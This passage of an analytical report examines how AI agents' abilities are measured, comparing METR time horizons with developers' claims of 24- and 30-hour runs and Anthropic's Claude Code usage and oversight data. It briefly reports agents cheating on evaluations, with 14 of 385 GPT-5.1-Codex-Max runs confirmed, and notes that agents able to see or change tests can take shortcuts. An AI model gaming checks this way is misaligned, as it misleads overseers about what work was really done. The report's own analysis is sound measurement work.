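If an agent retries until something passes, a test that sometimes accepts wrong solutions can make many tasks the agent can't do look like successes. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution and one in five wrong ones. On a task the agent can't do, a single attempt passes 20% of the time, but at least one of four attempts passes 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time.

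METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' ability, reports that AlphaCode, a programming system, went from solving almost no problems on its first try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. In another study the review cites, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. But where no program could check the answers, the usual ways of choosing among them, such as a majority vote or a second model that scores them, stopped improving the results after several hundred attempts.

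Even an exact score can mislead if it varies from run to run. A program in the NanoGPT speedrun doesn't take the same time twice, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that ran fast by chance. When METR timed the agents' programs again, the gains shrank. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 they disappeared, and METR concluded that these models' gains had been only random variation. It also estimated that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

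Some agents pass the check by cheating. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs (under 4%). Counting those runs as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

When no program can score the work, a model might choose among the attempts. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models in METR's November update were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person could choose instead, but reading four long pieces of work to find the good one may take more time than the extra attempts save.

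### Token and time limits

A benchmark has to stop an agent at some point, and the agent's score depends on when. METR stops each run when it reaches a token or time limit, and counts an unfinished run as a failure. Suppose an agent would eventually solve 60% of a set of tasks, but needs more than five million tokens for a quarter of the ones it solves. With a limit of five million tokens it scores 45%, and someone who saw only that score would underestimate the agent.

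METR tries to set the token limit high enough that raising it further would hardly change the results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had allowed in any evaluation until then, partly because its setup used more tokens for each action. The gain beyond five million tokens was modest. Some models' scores also jumped at the very end, when a message reminded them to submit their solution before the tokens ran out, apparently because they had already done the work but not submitted it.

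The UK's AI Security Institute has used a limit for the opposite reason. According to METR, the institute capped tokens at 2.5 million in one evaluation because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. A lower limit can make a test hard enough to distinguish between strong models, but the resulting time horizon describes agents working under that limit.

The limit also affects how best to use a token budget. Thirty-two million tokens would allow one long attempt or six attempts of about five million each. If the long attempt succeeds only slightly more often than a short one, six short attempts will solve more tasks, provided someone can recognise the successful one. METR's time horizon doesn't give agents this advantage, because all six of an agent's runs on a task count towards the estimate, whereas an agent on RE-Bench could keep its best score.

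People and agents may also work differently when they know how much time they have. Someone with a week may spend the first day preparing and have nothing to hand in by the evening, so their score after eight hours will be lower than that of a person who had only eight hours. METR's review recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how their work will be scored, though it says nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

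### Cost per human hour

An hour of running an agent and an hour of an engineer's work have different prices, so equal time doesn't mean equal cost. The repeated-attempt formula also works for money. If an attempt costs *C*, the expected cost of a success is C / p, again only if the attempts are independent. METR's review traces this measure to a 2025 paper on "cost-of-pass", which also proposed giving each problem to whichever model or human expert could solve it most cheaply.

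In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. For a task as long as the agent's 50% time horizon, he divided the cost of an attempt by the length of the task. An agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 per human hour, however long the agent runs. On the same chart, a human software engineer cost at best $120 an hour.

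| Agent | Lower estimate per human hour | Higher estimate per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest point | $13 where extra spending stops helping much |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest point | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

Each agent costs more per human hour as its tasks approach the longest it can manage. Half the attempts at the 50% time horizon fail, so a finished task costs even more. At $120 per human hour, a GPT-5 attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, the same as the engineer. If attempts were independent, a success would cost $480 on average, but on a task GPT-5 always fails, more attempts would only add to the cost.

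Ord found moderate evidence that the cost per human hour was rising as time horizons grew. If so, part of the rise in time horizons came from spending more on each task, and agents would be able to do some long tasks well before those tasks were affordable. He cautioned that METR had estimated the OpenAI figures from the prices of an older model, and that the true costs could be several times lower. This matters a good deal for the conclusion because o3 and GPT-5 are the agents whose costs reach the human level.

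The method probably makes agents look more expensive than they are. The chart's horizontal axis shows the most an agent may spend on any one attempt, and many attempts finish for much less. Suppose an agent solves most two-hour tasks for $1 but needs up to $10 for a few much longer ones. Those long successes help raise its 50% time horizon, so the horizon reaches two hours only when the limit is $10. Dividing $10 by two hours gives $5 per human hour, although a typical two-hour task costs the agent 50 cents per human hour. The overstatement may differ between agents, which also weakens the evidence for a rising trend.

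All the models in Ord's analysis date from 2025 or earlier, so his dollar figures are a poor guide to late-2026 prices. Cost still matters for the newest agents, though, because Kinniment and colleagues found in the November 2026 update that agents do somewhat worse on more expensive tasks. An agent's average success rate over a mixed set of tasks therefore overstates its success on the expensive ones.

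## Models reported to work for 24 or 30 hours

When developers announce a new model, they sometimes report the longest time it has worked without stopping. In September 2025 Anthropic reported more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in November OpenAI reported more than 24 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its Codex programming agent. METR tested both models and estimated 50% time horizons of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and under three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both sets of figures can be right, because the companies measured agent run time and METR measured human task time. But the companies disclosed so little about the long runs that outsiders can't tell how much skilled work the runs replaced.

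### What the companies disclosed

*Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that Anthropic observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". It doesn't name the tasks or state how many runs Anthropic started, whether the results worked, or how often a person helped.

Anthropic told journalists that the model had built an entire software application with minimal oversight, according to Fortune (2025). The program had about 11,000 lines of code, and the model stopped only when it had completed the task, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, a launch-day news report. Edwards (2025) noted in *Anthropic says its new AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours* that the company still gave no specific details about the tasks.

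Writing the program probably took very little of the 30 hours. If a line averages ten tokens, 11,000 lines come to 110,000 tokens, which a model producing 100 tokens a second would write in about 18 minutes. The rest of the time must have gone on other things, such as planning, reading and testing code, waiting for programs to run, and rewriting parts that didn't work.

OpenAI wrote in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) that it had seen the model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours" in internal evaluations. It added that the model keeps revising its work, fixes failing tests and ultimately delivers a successful result, but it gave no success rate. OpenAI also published a trimmed, sped-up video of the model reorganizing the code of Codex's own command-line program. Viewers can't time the run from the video, and OpenAI didn't say whether it was one of the 24-hour runs. The Decoder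 pointed out that OpenAI had shared no details of the work.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and a long run eventually fills it. OpenAI said it made such long runs possible by training GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work with compaction, in which the agent condenses its session history to the most important parts when the window is nearly full, then continues. It can do this many times in one run. Anthropic released a context editing feature and a memory tool alongside Sonnet 4.5, also to let agents run longer. Some of the increase in run time may therefore have come from better management of the context window.

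### What METR measured

METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes, so METR considered the new model an improvement in line with the trend. OpenAI already had its 24-hour runs when it told METR that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

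METR also projected that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models could reach a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. If the 24 hours OpenAI reported had been a time horizon, the model would have been well past that worst case on the day of its release.

The longer runs didn't seem to come with longer time horizons. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, and the estimated time horizon with Codex was below an hour. These results are preliminary because METR couldn't run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR also suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different kind of work.

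METR first reported 113 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, according to a forum user's post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In January 2026 METR listed the model at 122 minutes, and at 164 minutes when METR ran the same tasks on new testing software. The table uses the 122-minute figure. It also includes Claude Opus 4, which could work for seven hours according to Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025).

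| Model | Reported run time | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Run time divided by time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 h | 86 min | 44 to 144 min | about 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 30 h | 122 min | 59 to 252 min | over 14 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | more than 24 h | 162 min | 75 to 350 min | over 8 |

The last column isn't a speed ratio, because the run times and time horizons come from different tasks. It does show that the two measures don't always change in proportion. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the reported run time more than quadrupled, while the time horizon rose by about 40%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer time horizon than Sonnet 4.5 but a shorter reported run time, although the confidence intervals for the two time horizons overlap a great deal.

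### How an agent can run for 25 hours on half-hour tasks

Suppose a company asks an agent to convert 150 test files to a new testing library. Each file takes an engineer 30 minutes and the agent 10. The agent converts them one at a time, running for 25 hours on work that would take the engineer 75 hours. But the files don't depend on each other, so under METR's rule for independent problems this is a half-hour task done 150 times.

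An agent with an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes, like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would convert about 120 of the files correctly. An engineer would have to find the other 30 and spend 15 hours redoing them. If a program detected each failure and the agent tried again, the 30 extra attempts would take five hours. At the same success rate, 24 of them would work, and the agent would have run for 30 hours and converted 144 of the 150 files. The second pass would probably convert fewer than 24, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Smaller files wouldn't help much either, since Nguyen and Fithian found that three-minute tasks are on average hardly easier for AIs than half-hour ones.

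The result would be very different if the 75 hours were a single piece of work in which each step depended on the earlier ones. Extending a curve through METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max far beyond METR's longest tasks gives a success rate of about 6% on a task that takes a human 75 hours. A company that started 40 such runs would still have a 92% chance of at least one success, if the runs were independent. A 50% time horizon takes failures into account, but the company could truthfully report that it had observed the model completing a task of that size even though 37 or 38 of the 40 runs had probably failed.

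Waiting can also make a run very long. Suppose an agent makes 30 changes to a large program and runs a 40-minute set of tests after each one. The tests take 20 hours, and if the agent's own work takes four, the run lasts 24 hours. On a computer that finishes each set of tests in four minutes, the same work would take six hours.

A better model may also need less time for the same problem. At its medium thinking setting, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than GPT-5.1-Codex on a software repair benchmark while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. OpenAI also introduced an "extra high" setting that makes the model think longer, for users who don't mind waiting. Run time therefore depends partly on a setting the user chooses.

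OpenAI's description of an agent that keeps fixing failing tests could fit either kind of work. If the failures are unrelated, each one is a small problem with a clear goal, and the agent can fix dozens without remembering much about the earlier ones. If each repair exposes another fault, METR would count the whole job as one long task. OpenAI didn't disclose enough about its runs to tell which kind they were.

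In the forum thread on METR's results, the commenter Cole Wyeth called Anthropic's claim dubious, arguing that anyone could get a 30-hour run from an older model by slowing down its output. Slowing a model down would lengthen the run without making the model more capable. The objection is weaker against the Sonnet 4.5 run, because Anthropic also reported a finished application, and Edwards notes that earlier agents typically lost coherence over long periods. An agent that can work for 30 hours can get through a long list of jobs overnight, which is useful even if none of them is hard.

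### Confusing human hours with run time

Some press reports described the long runs as if they were amounts of human work. Tom's Guide's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 can code for 30 hours straight* compared the 30 hours to nearly a full work week, which is an amount of human labour. VentureBeat wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could "complete tasks lasting more than 24 hours", which readers could easily take to mean tasks that would take a person 24 hours. Scott White, a product lead at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude could work "for extended time horizons", six months after METR had introduced "time horizon" as a term for human task time.

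Other writers have made the opposite mistake, treating a time horizon as a run time. In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 February Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026) presented this as "14.5 Hours Autonomous Coding at 50% Success". MindStudio's *Claude Opus 4.6 Runs Autonomous Tasks for 14.5 Hours at 50% Completion*, from a company that sells tools for building agents, described the figure as the time a model can run unsupervised before it fails half its tasks. MindStudio also attributed the test to Anthropic and claimed that no competing model had a comparable figure, although METR had published time horizons for models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

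The misreading can lead to bad planning. MindStudio advises its readers on how to log, divide up and budget for a 14-hour run. If Opus 4.6 worked four times as fast as a person, it would need under four hours for a task that takes a person 14.5 hours. An agent still working on that task after 14 hours would probably be stuck, and a customer who had planned for a 14-hour run might not notice. In March METR corrected an error in its model fitting, which lowered the 14.5-hour estimate to 12 hours, according to tdo.

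METR had rejected this reading four weeks before the Blockchain.News report, writing in a note of 22 January that "time horizon is not the length of time AIs can work independently" (METR, 2026). The confusion has continued, perhaps because the correct and incorrect descriptions are so similar. SmarterX's *AI Just Crossed a Major Threshold for Autonomous Work (And It's Accelerating)* opens with the question of how long an AI can work before it needs human help. Its answer is METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which it correctly describes as tasks equivalent to 320 minutes of human work. But METR's tasks involve no exchanges with a person, so the results can't show when an agent would need help.

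Aigazine made the same error with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, describing its 2 hours 42 minutes as the longest "autonomous-task duration" METR had published. If that figure were run time, it would contradict OpenAI's claim of more than 24 hours. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) attributes such errors partly to the chart's popularity, arguing that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme.

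### What a developer would have to publish

A long run could count as evidence of a model's ability if the developer published enough for readers to judge the work:

- The full task, including the instructions, the starting code and any plan a person had written, would let readers see whether it splits into independent pieces.
- The number of runs started, with the outcome of each, would show whether the reported run was typical or the best of many.
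- An account of how someone checked the result should include whether the agent could see or change the tests. A 24-hour run gives an agent plenty of time to find a shortcut.
- A list of interventions should give the minutes that people spent on each, since "minimal oversight" could mean one message or twenty.
- The run time should be split into time the model spent writing and time it spent waiting for programs, with the number of subagents.
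- Human task time would come from timed attempts or from an estimate.

Human task time is probably the hardest of these to supply. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. It relied on estimates for the rest. A developer could ask several engineers for estimates before the run starts, so that the agent's result doesn't influence their answers.

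Suppose OpenAI had reported 20 runs on a task that engineers estimated at 60 hours. Each run lasted 24 hours, nobody intervened, and 11 of the results passed both the tests and a review by the project's maintainers. Readers could calculate a success rate of 55% at 60 human hours. The 20 runs would have used 480 agent-hours, or about 44 for each success, which makes the speed ratio about 1.4. That would be strong evidence about this task, but the same model might still fail every attempt at another 60-hour task.

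## Claude Code turns of 42 minutes beside a five-hour horizon

Usage logs include short and failed runs as well as the record runs that companies choose to announce. On 18 February 2026, Anthropic published figures from its Claude Code logs, in which only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic presented this alongside METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The 42 minutes are agent run time, while the five hours are human task time. Many readers took the gap to mean that people were using only a small part of what the agent could do, but it almost disappears if Claude works seven times as fast as a person, because a 42-minute turn then covers 4.9 hours of human work.

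### How Anthropic timed a turn

Anthropic timed every turn from start to stop, including those that ended in a question or an interruption. It can follow a whole Claude Code session because Claude Code is its own product. It can't do the same for customers who build their own agents on its models, because it can't reliably link their separate requests. The turn figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person types the requests, and most of that work is programming.

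The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

It then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two causes and thinks others probably contributed. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space's newsletter issue *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* adds that the length recovered when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

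New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users don't change how they work. Suppose people start 100,000 turns a day and 100 of them last longer than 42 minutes. Newcomers then add 100,000 turns a day, of which 20 last longer than 42 minutes. The number of long turns rises from 100 to 120, but their share of all turns falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, so the 99.9th percentile drops below 42 minutes.

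Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, which shortens the turn without reducing the latitude the user gave it. Subagents working in parallel also shorten turns. People may attempt more ambitious tasks as they get used to the tool, which lengthens turns. The logs show only the combined effect of these changes and of changes in who uses the product.

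The length of a turn also depends on how it is measured. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on Claude Code logs from the software-analytics company's customers in spring 2026, counts whole clock minutes, including idle gaps. It gives a median of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, more than twice Anthropic's. Newer models, more willing users, Jellyfish's particular customers and its counting rule may each explain part of the difference.

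### Converting the 42 minutes into human hours

Coverage repeated the comparison with METR more often than it explained the units. A personal blog post, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), reduced it to "5 hours vs 42 minutes" under a headline saying that agents could handle far more than their users let them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* set METR's five hours beside Anthropic's claim of unused capability but left out the warning that the two measures are not directly comparable. Latent Space quoted the warning and explained that METR counts human-equivalent hours at a 50% success rate, whereas Anthropic counts run time at the extreme end of real use.

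Without adjustment, the figures suggest that the agent could do seven times as much as people let it. The table converts the figures at three speed ratios.

| Speed ratio | Human work covered by a 42-minute turn | Agent run time for a five-hour task | Human work covered by a 45-second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 hours | 100 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| 7 | 4.9 hours | 43 minutes | about 5 minutes |
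| 10 | 7 hours | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

At a ratio of 3, the gap shrinks from a factor of 7 to 2.4. At 7 the two figures agree, and at 10 the longest turns cover more human work than METR's time horizon. The ratio that closes the gap is very uncertain because METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a wide interval for Opus 4.5. The lower end matches 42 minutes of running at a ratio of 2.6, and the upper end at 29.

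The comparison also depends on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was only 27 minutes at 80% success. At a speed ratio of 7, a 42-minute turn covers about 11 times that much human work, so by this measure people whose turns last that long appear to be handing over too much.

For the three rows of the table, a curve through METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 predicts success rates of about 62% on a task of 2.1 human hours, 50% on one of 4.9 hours and 45% on one of seven hours. The agent would therefore be predicted to fail 38% to 55% of METR-style tasks that kept it busy for 42 minutes, depending on which of the three ratios is right. Most people who depend on the result would not consider such tasks well within the agent's ability.

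### Why the right speed ratio is unknown

Calculating the speed ratio for these turns requires the human task time for the same work, but Anthropic had only the run times. METR doesn't publish its agents' exact run times, and the ratio of 8.5 from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* applies to office-type tasks.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that seven METR staff saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 when they used Claude Code. These factors don't show how agent run time relates to human task time, because they divide the estimated time without AI by the time the person spent, not by the time the agent ran. If an engineer spends 10 minutes giving instructions for a two-hour task and the agent runs for an hour, the time savings factor is 12 but the speed ratio is 2. METR has since begun a larger study of Claude Code conversations,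 through a programme described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). Its early results compare Claude's guesses of the unaided time with how long the work took using different models, but METR had not finished its write-up when Anthropic described the programme.

Even a measured average could mislead, because run time can change while the human task time stays the same. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an experiment on how coding agents respond to automatic checks, Claude's runs lasted 17 to 27 minutes without a test program to check its work against and 65 to 221 minutes with one. An agent that can see failing tests keeps working on them, so its speed ratio falls even if the result is better.

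The model's speed has a similar effect. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents three hours for each task at a computer's command line, found that the time per step ranged from 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 to 141 seconds for Hunyuan hy4. Hunyuan needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, which would take about 22 minutes at MiniMax's pace and 2 hours 16 minutes at Hunyuan's. The fastest agents can also finish long tasks in short runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks in a median of 24 minutes each, well under the three-hour limit.

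An average speed ratio is also especially unreliable for the longest turns, because they include both large jobs and jobs where the agent was slow. Suppose one agent works steadily for 42 minutes at a speed ratio of 7, while another works for 7 minutes at the same ratio and waits 35 minutes for tests to run. The first agent has done 4.9 hours of human work, while the second has done 49 minutes, so its speed ratio over the whole turn is only 1.2.

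Jellyfish found examples of such waiting in a small sample of its longest runs. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. Agents working on user interfaces and data pipelines were also idle much of the time, while those working on login and access controls waited less.

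Jellyfish's output figures also suggest that the longest turns achieve no more per minute than short ones, and may well achieve less. The longest 0.1% of turns produced about 0.4 commits each (a commit is a saved set of changes to a program), roughly 20 times as many as turns below the 90th percentile. But these longest turns lasted at least 94 minutes, against a median of one minute for all turns. Commits are a crude measure because they vary in size. If the longest turns do achieve less per minute, a ratio of 7 is too high for them and part of the gap between 42 minutes and five hours would remain, though nobody can say how much without human times for the same turns.

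### Differences that no speed ratio removes

Even if someone measured the ratio and found it to be exactly 7, which would put the two figures in the same unit, they would still describe different things.

METR's five-hour horizon is defined at a 50% success rate, while 42 minutes is the 99.9th percentile of turn length, whether or not the work succeeded. There is no particular reason to compare those two points. At a ratio of 7 between human time and run time, the median turn covers about five minutes of human work, so using the median would make the gap look much larger. A high enough percentile would close or reverse the gap, since about a thousand in every million turns last longer than 42 minutes.

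A task can also take several turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical one has about four turns. On a five-hour task, the agent may work for 15 minutes, stop to ask the user a question, work for 20 more, and then spend ten on a change the user requests. It has run for 45 minutes in total, but its longest turn is 20 minutes. Turn length can also overstate the length of a task, when a user asks for many unrelated small repairs in one message.

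According to Kwa, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. People at work choose tasks they need done. In the same set of 400,000 sessions, 26% were about fixing something broken and 14% were planning or working out how existing software behaved. An engineer whose jobs that day each take ten minutes will produce short turns, however capable the agent is and however much the engineer trusts it. The length of ordinary requests is therefore a poor measure of the limit of a model's ability.

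Finally, nobody can answer questions during a METR run, whereas Claude Code often stops to consult its user. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for such stops, and found that the agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and needed a password or other access in 12%. An agent that stops for a password has not reached the limit of its ability, and its user may trust it completely.

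Users also interrupt Claude for a mix of reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Only some of these interruptions reflect reluctance to let a capable agent continue.

### What Anthropic's other evidence supports

Anthropic wrote that METR tests models in an idealized setting, without human interaction or real consequences, and that the five-hour figure measures the difficulty of a task. It added in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two metrics. It included the comparison to explain to readers who knew METR's result why the Claude Code figures were so much lower.

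Yet the main text then combines the two figures, concluding that together they suggest the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle". The claim doesn't depend on METR, though. Anthropic had already used two observations from its own data to announce a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly between October and January. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, turn length would have jumped with each release. The steady rise suggests that people were learning to trust the tool, giving it larger jobs, or benefiting from improvements to Claude Code. This is reasonable evidence that something other than the model was limiting run time in October, since people later let agents run much longer without a comparable jump in model capability.

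But a smooth curve doesn't rule out the model's contribution, because users switch to a new model gradually, which can spread a sudden change over time. Jellyfish separated its data by model and found that, among the longest turns, Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes, while Opus 4.7 climbed above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Anthropic's figures also don't show whether the longer turns were more successful. An agent that ran for 45 minutes in January may have finished a job that users would not have given it in October, or it may have spent longer waiting for tests.

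If hobby projects explain part of the January peak, that complicates the idea of an overhang. People may let an agent run for 45 minutes on a game they are writing for fun but stop it after ten on their employer's payment system, where a mistake would do more harm. The shorter run would then reflect good judgment about the stakes, and giving the agent more latitude would not be an improvement.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude classified each session's difficulty and judged whether it had succeeded. Together, the two changes make it unlikely that staff were simply paying less attention and accepting worse work.

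They don't show that latitude lagged behind capability, though. Anthropic's models improved over the same months, so the staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, in which case latitude kept pace. The number of interventions per session also depends on how long sessions are. If a typical session went from six turns to three, interventions per turn would have risen from 0.9 to 1.1 even though interventions per session fell.

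A company could test for an overhang directly by randomly assigning users' sessions with the same model to different levels of supervision. In some, the user would approve every action, and in others the agent would carry on until it finished or asked for help. If the less supervised sessions produced work of the same quality with no more damage, the extra supervision was unnecessary. The experiment would need to include jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, because supervision is most likely to be worthwhile there.

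Comparisons between users come somewhat closer to this than the trend over time. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Newcomers had access to the same product, so capability alone can't explain why they gave it less freedom. The default settings, which require approval for each action, explain some of the difference. People who reach 750 sessions may also have kept using it because their work suited it better or they got better results.

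More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This suggests that many newcomers could safely approve fewer individual actions while they keep watching, but it isn't evidence that agents could do seven times as much as people let them.

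### Counting tool calls instead of minutes

Anthropic could not time turns for agents that customers built themselves, so it analyzed individual tool calls instead. Claude rated the autonomy of each call in a random sample of 998,481 on a scale of 1 to 10, and also scored its risk. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following a person's explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

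The autonomy scores don't measure time, and they don't follow task difficulty. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8. A reminder is easy to send and nobody needs to check it first, but a person would usually want to decide whether a bug fix goes live, even if the agent had written it alone.

By counting calls, Anthropic also estimated that 73% had some form of human involvement and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Involvement was more common on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code (87% of calls), than on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (67%). Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement shares as upper limits.

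However, these are shares of calls, not of jobs or customers. A job with 200 calls has 40 times as many chances of entering the sample as a job with five. Suppose customers run 90 short jobs of five calls each and 10 long jobs of 200 calls each. The long jobs account for 2,000 of the 2,450 calls, or 82%. If a person supervises every short job and none of the long ones, people are involved in 90% of jobs but only 18% of calls.

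The bias is easy to correct if each call's job is known. Weighting each call by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of calls in its job, makes every job count equally. Anthropic couldn't do this because it had no reliable way to group a customer's requests into jobs. It acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many successive actions, such as repeated file edits, and describes the sample as reflecting the volume of agent activity.

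This affects one of the study's most quoted results, that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls. If a coding job takes 50 calls and any other job takes 10, coding could make up half the calls but only one in six jobs. The data therefore don't support The Decoder's headline that agents "barely exist anywhere else." Coding may well be the largest use, but the share of calls doesn't measure how many people or companies use agents for other work.

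Tool calls also vary in how much they accomplish. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs, follows an agent through 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The total of 98 measures how busy the agent was, but somebody assessing the harm would care about those two actions. The study also notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so an agent that struggles can appear more autonomous than one that gets the job right at once.

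A new model can also change the count. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared 2,837 of his own Claude Code tasks before and after he moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Average tool calls per task rose from 8.9 to 12.9, and output tokens rose about 2.5 times. This was one user's work, not a controlled experiment, and the later tasks may have been different. But if a company saw calls per task rise by 44% across its staff, it couldn't assume that the staff had started giving the agent more responsibility.

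### Who makes the decisions in a session

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study that measures latitude more directly than minutes or calls do. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and credit each one to the user or to Claude. The study separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

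People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A user can therefore leave Claude to work for a long time without giving it much say over what it works on. Turn duration alone can't distinguish someone who specifies a program in detail and then waits an hour from someone who asks Claude to find something useful to build.

The study also measures how much Claude does after each user message. On average, Claude took about 10 actions and wrote about 2,400 words per turn, though some messages set off over 100 actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Activity only doubled between these groups, so an agent may still be fairly active when its user makes nearly every decision.

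Claude also took more actions per prompt for users who knew the subject better, about five for people it rated as novices at the task and 12 for experts. Part of that difference comes from the kinds of work that experts bring. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41%, compared with about 140% before the adjustment.

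Experts' sessions were also more likely to succeed. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work that matched the request. Novices met that standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher met it in 28–33%. The same models therefore do more, and succeed more often, for people who know what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer. If some of Claude's ability goes unused, reluctance to delegate is only part of the reason. A novice who stopped approving each action would probably not get an expert's results.

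None of these measures shows how long the work would take a human. Anthropic estimated each task's value from freelance job postings and found that the average rose by 27% over the seven months. It uses these prices to compare tasks over time and warns against taking the dollar amounts literally. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. That includes agents started by a script or a schedule, which can run for hours with nobody to interrupt them.

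## OpenAI's count of agent-workdays

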